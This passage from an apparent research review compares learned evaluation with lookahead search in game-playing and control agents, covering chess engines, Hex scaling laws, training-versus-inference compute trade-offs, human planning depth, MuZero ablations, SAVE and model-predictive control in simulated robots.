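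After each move, their program compared the network's estimates from before and after the move, as in TD-Gammon's training, and used the difference to adjust both the policy and the values. For example, if the network's estimate of the player's expected score was 0.50 before the move and its estimate of the opponent's was 0.40 afterwards, the player's had risen to 0.60. The move had turned out 0.10 better than estimated, so training made it more probable.

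A network trained this way can quickly settle on a few moves and stop trying alternatives. The usual remedy, an *entropy bonus*, rewards the network for spreading its probabilities over all legal moves, including terrible ones. Miłosz and colleagues instead penalised the network for abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly. Some versions also sampled moves less randomly once the game seemed decided. They trained each version for 2,000 steps, using one move from each of 1,024 games per step.

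| Version of the network | Puzzles solved | Elo relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Chessformer | 93.9% | 0 |
| New penalty, adaptive sampling | 94.9% | +12 |
| New penalty, ordinary sampling | 94.7% | +17 |
| Entropy bonus, adaptive sampling | 94.9% | −6 |
| Trained only on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | −258 |

The gains in playing strength are small. Each has a margin of error of about 8 rating points, and the best of several versions is likely to look stronger than it is. In a direct match of 1,000 games, the version rated 17 points higher scored 52% against the original. The improvement was clearer on the hardest tactics, where the adaptive version's solve rate for forced mates in four rose from 77% to 81%.

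The last row shows a copy of the same network that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzle solutions alone, for the same number of steps. It made by far the largest gain on new puzzles but scored only 22% in games against the original network. They attribute this to training on a fixed set of positions unlike those that arise in the network's own games. The network may have learned to play for combinations that aren't there, because every puzzle contains a winning move and most game positions don't.

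Ruoss and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind between puzzle accuracy and playing strength. Their 270M transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search (95.4% compared with 95.6%), but its tournament rating was 171 points lower. Puzzle accuracy therefore does not show whether a network can do without search in complete games.

The additional training mainly promoted moves that the original network had nearly chosen. In 71% of the positions that the original got wrong, the correct move was its second choice. In 390 positions, the original had given the correct move a probability below 5%, and neither of the two trained versions that Miłosz and colleagues examined in detail found the move in any of them. A search can still find such moves if it runs long enough.

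Training for searchless play could make a network less useful for guiding search. Miłosz and colleagues sampled different sequences of four half-moves from the starting position until they had covered 95% of the probability. This took about 22,000 sequences for the original network and 1,400 for a version with the new penalty. A search that starts from a narrower policy may overlook good alternatives, but they tested the networks only without search, so the effect on a player that searches is unknown.

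### Adding depth to a small and a larger network

Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, trained two transformers on five million positions from ChessBench and compared them using the same type of search at different depths. The networks learned to place positions with similar winning chances close together in an abstract space. The player prefers moves that lead toward won positions in this space, and keeps only the three most promising positions at each step of its search. The table gives the ratings by search depth, in half-moves.

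| Network | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8M parameters | 2,067 | 2,282 | 2,388 | 2,487 | 2,548 |
| 41M parameters | 2,115 | 2,318 | 2,433 | 2,538 | 2,593 |

Increasing the search depth from 2 to 6 added 481 points for the small network and 478 for the larger one. The larger network was 36 to 51 points stronger at every depth, so almost all of its improvement carried over to the player that used search. At these depths, searching one half-move deeper added more strength than using a network with five times as many parameters. The networks differ too little in strength to show how a major improvement would change the benefit of search, and Hamara and colleagues did not test either network without lookahead.

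Extra depth helps less as the search gets deeper. For the larger network, the third half-move added 203 points and the sixth added 55. Hamara and colleagues attribute the final drop to the narrowness of the search, which cannot return to a good line after discarding it.

### Stockfish's small network

Stockfish's developers used learned values to strengthen its search. Early versions evaluated positions with hand-written rules, and Hamara and colleagues argue that the rule writers' chess knowledge became the limiting factor. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network but still uses alpha-beta search. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the network learned from the evaluations of an earlier version of Stockfish that relied on human chess knowledge.

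Stockfish's network is designed for speed. A move changes only a few squares, so the program can update the network's first calculations instead of repeating them for the whole board. A larger network might judge each position better, but Stockfish would then examine far fewer positions. Ruoss and colleagues point out that the value estimates in such engines are therefore not necessarily the best a network could provide.

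Two Stockfish players in the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues show how much playing strength depends on how a search divides its time among moves. Both used the same network and about 1.5 seconds per position. One searched every legal move for 50 milliseconds. The other could drop weak moves early and search promising ones more deeply, and it was 224 points stronger.

A large network can also recognise things that a deep search with a small network misses. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a lost position against Stockfish, built a *fortress*, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side cannot break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated itself seven pawns ahead. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Without any search, the 2024 Chessformer gave the only drawing move a 93% probability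 and rated a draw by far the most likely result.

More search did not help because the evaluation was wrong in the same way throughout the tree, as it was for KataGo with ring-shaped groups. A fortress has no forced ending within the search's reach to reveal the mistake. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to illustrate their network's strengths, so it does not show how often such positions occur.

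Elo gains among the strongest chess engines are now small. Monroe and colleagues report that Stockfish gained about 46 points between versions 16 and 17, after 14 months of work by a project that tests more than 10,000 possible changes a year. Replacing Leela's convolutional network with the Chessformer added more than twice as much under similar test conditions, and Leela engines using Chessformer networks with search went on to beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

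## Hex and four-in-a-row: trading training against search

Chess networks are hard to compare because strong players often draw and nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play. Hex on a small board avoids both problems. It also takes little enough compute that one researcher can train hundreds of players and measure how much search a given amount of training replaces.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made that measurement. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two opposite sides wins. There are no draws. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones used it to anchor the Elo scale, with perfect play rated zero and weaker players rated below zero.

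### Rating 2,800 snapshots

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and the best of them matched the Hex program MoHex. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. During training, every model searched a tree of 64 nodes per move, with each simulation adding about one node. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models as they trained and had them play about 700 million games against one another. Each pair played half its games with the colours swapped, because moving first is an advantage.

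Between random and perfect play, the best rating available rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, which means winning 70% of games against the player with half as much. (Jones rounds this to two thirds.)

The compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold each time the board's width increased by one. If that trend continued to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much training as on a 9×9 board. Small-board Hex is therefore unusual in that training can bring a program to perfect play.

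### Tenfold training for fifteenfold search

These ratings all came from games with 64 nodes per move. Jones then varied the search tree used during play from 1 node, where the program plays from its network alone, to 512 for a selection of the 9×9 snapshots. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve as the tree grew. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fits a formula to one of these curves, notes that training always used 64 nodes, so the differences along a curve come entirely from search during play.

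Jones next worked out which combinations of training and search reach the same rating with the least compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, until the search tree was down to a single node. For example, a player that used 225 units of compute per move would need 15 after ten times the training and 1 after a hundred times.

The exchange rate applies to compute rather than the number of nodes, and a larger network uses more compute at each node. If the better-trained network uses three times as much compute per node, the tree has to shrink by a factor of 45 for total compute to fall by a factor of 15.

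Jones had expected compute to help much more during play than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions it may meet. Jones offers this as an afterthought and did not test it. It also doesn't explain why the factor is 15 rather than, say, 5.

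### When the extra training pays for itself

The exchange rate makes it possible to calculate how much a program must play before extra training saves compute overall. Let C be the compute spent on training, and P the compute spent on all the games the program will ever play. Ten times the training changes the total from C + P to 10C + P/15. The total falls if

10C + P/15 < C + P

which simplifies to P > 9C × 15/14, or about 9.6C.

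The longest 9×9 training runs generated about two billion positions, with a 64-node search in each. If we ignore the compute for updating the network, C is the compute needed for about two billion moves at that search budget, and 9.6C is enough for about 19 billion. One player makes at most 41 moves in a 9×9 game, so the program would have to play at least 470 million games before the extra training reduced total compute.

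A smaller increase in training saves as much compute as it uses after much less play. If the exchange rate also holds for steps smaller than tenfold, multiplying the training by k divides the compute for play by about k^1.18. The table shows the result for a program that initially spends 20 times as much compute on play as on training.

| Compute for training | Compute for play | Total |
|---|---|---|
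| C | 20C | 21C |
| 4.3C | 3.6C | 7.9C |
| 10C | 1.3C | 11.3C |

Ten times the training compute nearly halves the total, but 4.3 times reduces it even more. Increasing the training compute, C, by 1% adds 0.01C and reduces the compute for play, P, by about 1.18%, or 0.0118P. The total is lowest when these two changes are equal, which happens when P is 0.85C. About 54% of all compute then goes to training and 46% to play.

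Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* proves the general rule that if multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a program divide its compute for play by 10^α, total compute is lowest when a fraction α/(α + β) of it goes to training. The split is close to even unless α or β is far larger than the other. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning to predict how much compute developers of language models will use for training and for running them.

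The rule assumes that developers can move compute freely between training and play. In a tournament with a fixed time per move, thinking time left unused can't be put toward training.

### Why search can still add strength

Jones's exchange rate describes how much search a fixed standard requires, which is only one of the four meanings of reliance on search. The gain from search need not fall with it. Suppose that ten times the training and fifteen times the search each add 500 points, up to the limit of perfect play:

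| Training | Rating with 64 nodes | Rating with 960 nodes | Gain from the larger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1,000 | −500 | 500 |
| 10C | −500 | 0 | 500 |
| 100C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten times the training, the player needs 64 nodes instead of 960 to reach −500. The larger search still adds 500 points, as it did before. It stops helping only at 100C, where the player is already perfect with 64 nodes.

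The numbers in the table are invented, but a constant exchange rate implies this pattern whenever extra training adds a constant number of points. More search then raises every network's strength by the same amount, as it roughly did for the KataGo networks in Go. Real curves level off gradually as they approach perfect play, so the gain from search shrinks before it disappears.

### How the exchange rate changes with strength

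Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended Jones's Hex experiments and found that the rate at which training replaces search depends on how well the program plays. For weak players, 10 times the training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about 40. For strong players, 40 times the training compute reduced it by a factor of only about 13. The trade-off disappeared close to perfect play, where a single combination of training and search used the least compute both in training and during play.

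In their data, larger networks alone did not raise the rating above about −500, which means an expected score of 5% against a perfect player. Further improvement required more nodes. Jones's rule that search can shrink to a single node therefore holds only for moderate standards of play. But the networks were small, and Villalobos and Atkinson fitted their curves to models that followed one plan for increasing size and training, so a different design might go further without search.

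The break-even point is not very sensitive to the rate. At the rate for weak players, ten times the training reduces total compute once P exceeds 9.2C. If the rate for strong players applies evenly over its range, ten times the training cuts the compute for play only about fivefold, and the threshold rises to about 11.3C. Most of the threshold comes from the additional 9C of training, which is the same in both cases.

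### Other small games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Ratings again rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute until the agents approached perfect play, but ten times the compute added only about 220 points, less than half as much as in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but they suggest it may come from the games or from the shape of the networks, since Jones varied the number of layers and they didn't.

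They also gave Connect Four agents a fixed amount of compute per move, so an agent with a larger network could run fewer simulations. Play improved at first as networks grew, but the largest networks did not follow this trend. With more compute per move, the trend continued to larger network sizes. These agents had trained until they stopped improving, so lack of training doesn't explain the result. A network that leaves too little compute for search is probably a poor choice, even if its estimates are better.

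A larger network can also play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), agents for checkers and the African board game Oware became stronger with size up to a point and then weaker. The agents hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings got higher ratings. In both games, many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The largest networks became more accurate on these positions and less accurate on the early ones that matter more. Training can't be traded against search in such a case, because training a larger network takes more compute and replaces no search.

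The same work gives some support to Jones's explanation that training has to cover a whole range of positions. In Connect Four, the value estimates became less accurate as positions became rarer. The rare positions were mostly late ones with few continuations left, and a conventional search program could solve them exponentially faster than the common ones. In this game, search therefore takes the least computation in many of the positions where the network is least reliable, which is a good reason to keep at least a small search.

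More recently, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a variant of AlphaZero with another training method, KLENT, in 9×9 Go. Agents trained with either method became stronger when they ran more simulations during play, so the benefit of search during play isn't limited to networks from AlphaZero's training loop. The comparison doesn't measure how much additional training would replace a given amount of search.

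### AlphaZero learns four-in-a-row

A rating can't show whether a player improved because it judges positions better or because it looks further ahead. Researchers have tried to separate these two causes using a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to line up four wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many to memorise, but people can learn the rules in a minute.

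In *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*, Zheng and colleagues (2022) followed AlphaZero agents as they learned. The agents' value estimates improved and their planning depth increased. Both contributed to playing strength, but the quality of the policy contributed most.

The policy also made the search deeper. Early in training, it spreads its probabilities over many moves. As it learns, it concentrates them on a few, so the search considers fewer moves in each position. If a search considers ten moves in every position, 100 simulations cover a complete tree only two moves deep. If it considers two, they reach a depth of between six and seven. Planning depth can therefore increase while the amount of search stays the same, which makes it a poor measure of how much a player relies on search.

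Planning depth contributed less to strength late in training, as one would expect if a better network leaves fewer errors for search to correct. But planning depth measures only how far the search reaches, so this result doesn't show that the agents could have stopped searching.

Strong play in ordinary games can also hide gaps in what an agent has learned. Lin, Lake and Ma (2024), in *Limitations in planning abilities in AlphaZero*, reported that an AlphaZero agent for four-in-a-row played well but failed 45% of a set of puzzles. Supplementing its policy and value outputs with features that people use improved its accuracy by 13%. Another version of the study, *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, gives a failure rate of 93% and an improvement of 15%. The size of the weakness is therefore uncertain, but both versions found that self-play had not taught the agent some knowledge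 that helps people solve these puzzles.

### How far ahead people plan

Zheng and colleagues compared AlphaZero with earlier findings on how people improve at four-in-a-row, from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Nobody can directly observe how many moves ahead a person looks, so van Opheusden and colleagues inferred it from the settings of a program they wrote to imitate human play.

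The program evaluates a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with an empty fourth square, and giving each pattern a weight. It then builds a search tree by repeatedly extending the sequence of moves that currently looks best for both players, dropping moves that look much worse than the best one. After each extension, it stops with a fixed probability. It also adds random noise to its evaluations and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do.

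Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the program's settings to each person's moves. They then ran the fitted program on 5,482 positions and measured the length of the line it considered best. The average length is the person's estimated *planning depth*. It depends mainly on the probability that the program stops after each extension. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% cuts the average number of extensions from 100 to 50.

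Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions, and their ratings rose by 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of these points (give or take about 11) to deeper planning and 46 (give or take about 12) to overlooking fewer patterns. The quality of the players' evaluations declined slightly, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points.

Data from a mobile game gave a somewhat different result. Among 1,000 users who had each played at least 100 games, planning depth and the quality of evaluations both increased with practice, as they did in AlphaZero's training. The app's users started with worse evaluations than the laboratory group, so they had more to learn.

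These conclusions depend on people evaluating positions and searching roughly as the program does. Suppose a player learns to recognise a winning pattern that is missing from the program's evaluation. The player finds the right move at a glance, but the program may reproduce it only by searching deeper. Better judgement would then look like more planning, and the study is meant to tell the two apart.

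Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but several checks support their interpretation. Stronger players had greater planning depth in all 22 versions of the program for which the researchers could calculate it. The squares the program considered in its search also correlated with the squares people looked at (0.54), although the researchers had fitted the program only to people's moves. When players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, their estimated depth increased, as it should if it measures how much they calculate.

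The increase in depth with expertise is more certain than the depth itself. The estimates of four to six moves are higher than players report, partly because the program often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops once its decision is unlikely to change gives lower depths, though they still rise with expertise.

Players given 20 seconds per move planned further ahead than those given 5 seconds but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

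Practised players planned deeper and took slightly less time per move. In a memory test, they reproduced the patterns that matter in the game better than beginners did. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising these patterns faster lets players evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead. If so, what people learned made their search more efficient, much as AlphaZero's policy does.

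This is the opposite of what happened to the overtrained rats, which stopped planning and acted from habit. But the rats repeated one action in an unchanging situation, while a board game player keeps facing new positions that they have no stored response for.

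## MuZero: search during training and search when acting

Jones's Hex experiments varied the amount of search during play but not during training. Researchers have measured the effects of search in each phase separately with MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, by removing search from training, play or both.

### A model that predicts only what the search needs

AlphaZero needs the rules of a game to know which position follows a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model instead. MuZero can therefore also play Atari video games, where it isn't given rules to search with.

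The model consists of three neural networks. The *representation function* turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a *hidden state*, which is a block of numbers. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value estimate.

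MuZero runs MCTS much as AlphaZero does, but on hidden states. To add a leaf, a simulation calls the dynamics function once to produce the new hidden state and the prediction function once to evaluate it. The program checks for illegal moves only at the real current position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned to avoid them, and a simulation can continue past the end of a game.

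Training starts from a recorded stretch of play. The program computes a hidden state from the first observation, then applies the dynamics function once for each of the next five actions the agent took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, the predicted policy with the share of search simulations given to each action, and the predicted value with a target. Training doesn't require the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen.

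In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari games it is

z = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹r₉ + γ¹⁰ν

where the r terms are the next ten real rewards, ν is the search's estimate for the state ten steps later, and γ is 0.997. For Atari, then, MuZero does train on values from its search, as Efroni and colleagues had recommended for AlphaGo Zero.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, using 800 simulations per move. In Atari, it used 50 simulations per action and outscored R2D2, the previous best agent, which uses no model, in 42 of 57 games.

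### One network at different search budgets

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much search helps when MuZero acts. Throughout training in Go and the Atari game Ms. Pacman, they ran the same network with different numbers of simulations, including none. Search improved play modestly in Ms. Pacman and much more in Go, and both gains lasted throughout training.

A lasting gain is to be expected, since each improvement to the network also strengthens the search it learns from.

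Across all the Atari games, the fully trained agents' average score rose slightly as the number of simulations increased to about 100, then fell a little. The policy alone already played well, which Schrittwieser and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned the benefits of search during training. In Go, a network trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds played better with longer searches, up to 10 seconds, and matched AlphaZero searching with the true rules.

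They offer two explanations for the difference: the learned model may be less accurate for Atari, and Go may reward precise planning more.

Another MuZero experiment used no search, either in training or when acting. It trained the same kind of network on Ms. Pacman by *Q-learning*, which moves the estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This agent learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move in training, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, though it did considerably better with more.

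### Removing search from each role

MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose the actions that generate training data, and to choose actions when the trained agent is tested. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) describes versions of MuZero that use search for only some of these purposes.

The experiments used eight environments. Three are simulated control tasks: Acrobot (swing up and balance a double pendulum), Cheetah (run) and Humanoid (stand up). Two are Atari games, Hero and Ms. Pacman. The others are Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes; Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable; and Go on a 9×9 board. The search budget was 150 simulations in Go, 25 in Sokoban, 10 in Minipacman and 50 elsewhere.

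On their scale, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero. The last column gives the median over the eight environments.

| Version | Training targets from | Actions in training from | Actions in testing from | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one-step lookahead | policy | policy | 46.7 |
| Learn | full search | policy | policy | 68.5 |
| Data | one-step lookahead | full search | policy | 66.7 |
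| Learn+Data | full search | full search | policy | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | full search | full search | full search | 100 |

Using search for the targets adds about 22 points to the One-Step version, using it to generate data adds 20, and using it for both adds almost 44. The two roles therefore seem to help in different ways. Better targets correct the policy in states the agent already visits, while better actions during training take it to states it would otherwise rarely reach. Part of the improvement over One-Step may come from a difference in model training, since One-Step's model was trained to predict one step ahead instead of five.

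Search in testing adds only the last 10 points, but this median hides large differences between environments:

| Environment | Learn+Data | Learn | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
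| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |

In six of the eight environments, the network trained with search in both roles reached at least 87% of full MuZero's score when acting without search. In Acrobot it reached only a third, with a raw score of 203 instead of 620. In Go its win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, fell from 72% to 40%. These two environments raise the average gain from search in testing to 19 points, twice the median.

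The percentages can also make a loss look smaller than it is. In Sokoban, where the figure is 88.1%, the agent failed to solve 15% of the puzzles without search, compared with 3% with it.

The change in Go corresponds to about 235 points by the Elo formula. KataGo gained more than that from eight visits on the full board, though the board, opponent and networks were different.

The benefit of using search to produce training targets is clearest in Sokoban. The Data version acted with a full search during training, but its policy learned from one-step targets and solved nothing in testing. In Acrobot, the Learn version failed completely, apparently because of its model. It began to earn rewards when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct the agent's observations, but this extra training made little difference to the overall pattern of results.

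### How deep the training search must go

Hamrick and colleagues next limited the depth of the search during training, keeping the number of simulations the same, and tested the resulting policies without search. Depth made little difference in most environments. Even in Sokoban and Go, training with a search that looked only two steps ahead produced a reasonably good policy.

In Go, however, two-step search was not as good as deep search. The rank correlation between the depth of the training searches and the score was 0.96, so deeper searches almost always produced better policies. (Rank correlation measures how consistent an effect is rather than how large.) The correlations for Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman were between 0.5 and 0.6. In Minipacman the correlation was −0.88, so deeper search made the policy worse.

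They also simplified the search by balancing exploration against exploitation only for the first action and sampling every later action from the policy. This is close to the rollouts that Tesauro and Galperin used in backgammon, with a value estimate at the end. The simplified search worked as well as ordinary MCTS in every environment except possibly Go.

The number of simulations mattered more than how they were arranged. Training with more simulations produced better policies in nearly every environment, although using the largest numbers hurt performance in many of them.

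### More search after training

In a further test, which excluded Go, the trained agents used up to 625 simulations per action. Scores improved slightly with the larger budgets in Acrobot and Sokoban but fell in Minipacman. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the ordinary budget, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulate over long sequences.

Replacing the learned model with the real simulator tests whether MuZero gains little from search in Atari because its model is inaccurate. In Ms. Pacman, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, partly because the search used information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. But across the environments, the larger searches raised scores by a median of only about 2 points, so an inaccurate model does not explain the small gain in most of them.

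Errors in the value estimates hurt performance more. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a *breadth-first search*, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so with five simulations this search evaluates each action once and chooses the one with the highest value. This is the one-move form of searchless play, and it did much worse than taking the action directly from the policy. In chess, by contrast, AlphaZero's and Leela's networks both played better by comparing values than by following the policy.

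This is probably because MuZero's value estimates are accurate mainly for states its policy tends to reach. Estimates for states that follow unlikely actions have larger errors, and choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors overestimates. MCTS mostly avoids these states because the policy guides its search. This weakens the practical case for Bertsekas's one-step greedy choice, which needs reasonably accurate values after every action the agent compares, including those it would rarely take.

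### Search in unfamiliar mazes

Hamrick and colleagues tested a common argument for planning, that an agent with a good model can handle new situations without further training (*zero-shot generalisation*). They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply.

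With the real simulator, search helped somewhat more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the test mazes, and eventually fell with more search here too. Search fell short even with a perfect model of the new maze because the policy and values guiding it had been trained on other mazes. Bertsekas's drone, which replans at once after picking up a heavier load, would have the same problem if its search relied heavily on value estimates for the old weight.

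Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, view search when acting more favourably. They compare it with *background planning*, in which an agent trains its value estimates on imagined experience generated by its model, then acts without search. They argue that because the model is wrong early in training, the experience it generates can do lasting damage to a neural network's values, whereas a bad search affects only the current choice. In their experiments, modern agents that search when acting did as well as or better than agents that plan in the background, on both familiar and new tasks.

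This is consistent with the MuZero results because the agents learn their values differently. Alver and Precup's searching agents learn only from real experience, while their background planners learn partly from imagined rewards. MuZero trains on the output of its searches but combines it with real rewards, which probably protects it from some of the damage Alver and Precup describe.

### SAVE: training the values on the search

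The MuZero study did not test an agent that uses search only after training. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, 2019), an earlier DeepMind study, tested such an agent and also showed that search during training can leave a network dependent on search. The study introduced a method called Search with Amortized Value Estimates (SAVE).

SAVE learns a value for each action but no separate policy. Its search treats the network's estimate as the result of one earlier visit. If the network's estimate for an action is 0.60 and three simulations return 0.40, 0.50 and 0.50, the search averages all four numbers to get a value of 0.50. After the search, the agent trains on the updated values for all actions and on real experience through Q-learning.

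AlphaZero's method keeps only each action's visit count, which can mislead the network when the search is small. Suppose 95 of 100 actions immediately end the game. Ten random tries would miss all five safe actions about 58% of the time, and the network would then learn to prefer some of the bad actions because the search had visited them. SAVE would instead learn that these actions have low values. In a test environment built like this, with ten simulations per action, SAVE learned reliably, while an agent modelled on AlphaZero struggled. Both methods worked with large search budgets.

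Hamrick and colleagues then tested SAVE on tasks where the agent stacks blocks to reach a target or cover obstacles. There can be tens of thousands of possible actions, and the physics simulator is slow. All versions used this simulator as a perfect model. SAVE trained with ten simulations per action, and they tested it with between 0 and 50. They compared it with three other agents:

| Agent | Search in training | Result in testing |
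|---|---|---|
| SAVE | 10 simulations, values used as targets | best on all three tasks; more search adds small gains |
| SAVE without search values as targets | 10 simulations, only to choose actions | collapses without search |
| Q-learning | none | search adds little or nothing |
| Search with a pretrained value function | none | poor, even with 1,000 simulations |

The second agent in the table failed because search during training had kept its network's errors from being corrected. When the network overrated an action, the search usually selected a different one. The agent then never experienced the bad result, so the network never lowered its estimate. Without search, the agent acted on these uncorrected values. Searches larger than those used in training could also make it perform worse, because they used the same values at their leaves.

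Search helped the Q-learning agent little, if at all, even though its value estimates were weaker than SAVE's and, by the simplest form of the argument, it should have had more to gain. With so many actions, a short search needs good estimates to decide which actions to examine, so poor estimates leave more mistakes to correct but also make the search less able to find them.

With a search of ten simulations, SAVE gets more simulated experience per real action than Q-learning does. To check whether this explained the difference, Hamrick and colleagues trained the Q-learning agent for ten times as long on a harder task, building a track for a marble. The Q-learning agent still did worse than SAVE.

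### How long to plan at each step

A larger search during training gives better targets but leaves time for fewer of them. Moerland, Deichler and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Think Neither Too Fast Nor Too Slow* by fixing the total running time and varying the number of simulations per step. They used a version of AlphaGo Zero's method on three control tasks with a perfect model.

| Task | Total time | Best number of simulations per step |
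|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 500 seconds | 8 |
| MountainCar (rock a car up a hill) | 150 minutes | 32 |
| RaceCar (drive to a ball) | 270 minutes | 32 |

Both shorter and longer searches gave lower scores. In RaceCar, the agent completed 750 episodes with 16 simulations per step, 332 with 32 and 93 with 128. With 128 simulations, the policy improved more per episode but had too few episodes to learn from. With 16, the policy quickly became confident in actions that were not very good, probably because the short searches gave unreliable targets.

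These scores come from the end of training, when each agent was still acting with its own search budget. The agent with 128 simulations per decision had the largest budget but did worse in RaceCar than the agent with 32, so its longer searches did not make up for the learning it had missed.

The best budget depends on the total time allowed and on how long a simulation takes compared with a training update. Moerland and colleagues ran each configuration only three times and did not retune the other training settings for each budget, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the finding that the best budget lies between the extremes.

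## Simulated robot control: when adding search lowers performance

MuZero usually did as well or better with search at an ordinary budget. But in simulated robot control, a planner with an ordinary budget can severely lower the performance of an agent that does well without one, even if the agent's model is accurate. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a planner to one agent and removing the planner from another.

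The tasks include making a humanoid stand and a dog run. An action is a list of numbers that set the forces at the joints, with 61 numbers for the most complex body. No planner can try every possible action, so these planners sample some and replan after each step, a method called model predictive control.

### A planner added and a planner removed

TD-MPC2, a leading planning agent, learns a policy, value estimates and a model. Like MuZero's, the model predicts rewards and hidden states without reconstructing what the robot senses. For each decision, the planner starts with 512 sequences of three actions, 24 from the policy and the rest random. It scores each sequence by adding the three predicted rewards to the value estimate for the last predicted state, then samples new sequences near the 64 best. After six rounds, it picks one of the best sequences and carries out its first action. The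 model makes 512 × 3 × 6 = 9,216 predictions per decision.

MR.Q learns a similar model but doesn't plan with it. Learning to predict rewards and next states helps its networks represent the situation usefully, and its policy returns an action in one pass.

Chang and colleagues gave MR.Q the planner from TD-MPC2 and had TD-MPC2 act from its policy alone. The table shows ten of their 17 tasks. The dynamics error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual hidden states over three steps, in units of 10⁻⁵. Both agents' hidden states were given the same format to make these errors comparable. The value error is the difference between the planner's score for an action sequence and the true discounted reward. The last two columns show how much the planner changed the total reward.

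| Task | Dynamics error, MR.Q | Dynamics error, TD-MPC2 | Value error, MR.Q | Value error, TD-MPC2 | Change, MR.Q | Change, TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog stand | 8.6 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 3.7 | −238 | −349 |
| Dog run | 3.5 | 12.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 | −208 | +23 |
| Hopper stand | 2.5 | 21.2 | 3.1 | 33.9 | −28 | +236 |
| Humanoid stand | 5.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 41.2 | −757 | +234 |
| Humanoid walk | 12.2 | 8.8 | 14.9 | 40.6 | −291 | +273 |
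| Walker run | 3.0 | 4.4 | 12.5 | 12.2 | −263 | +158 |
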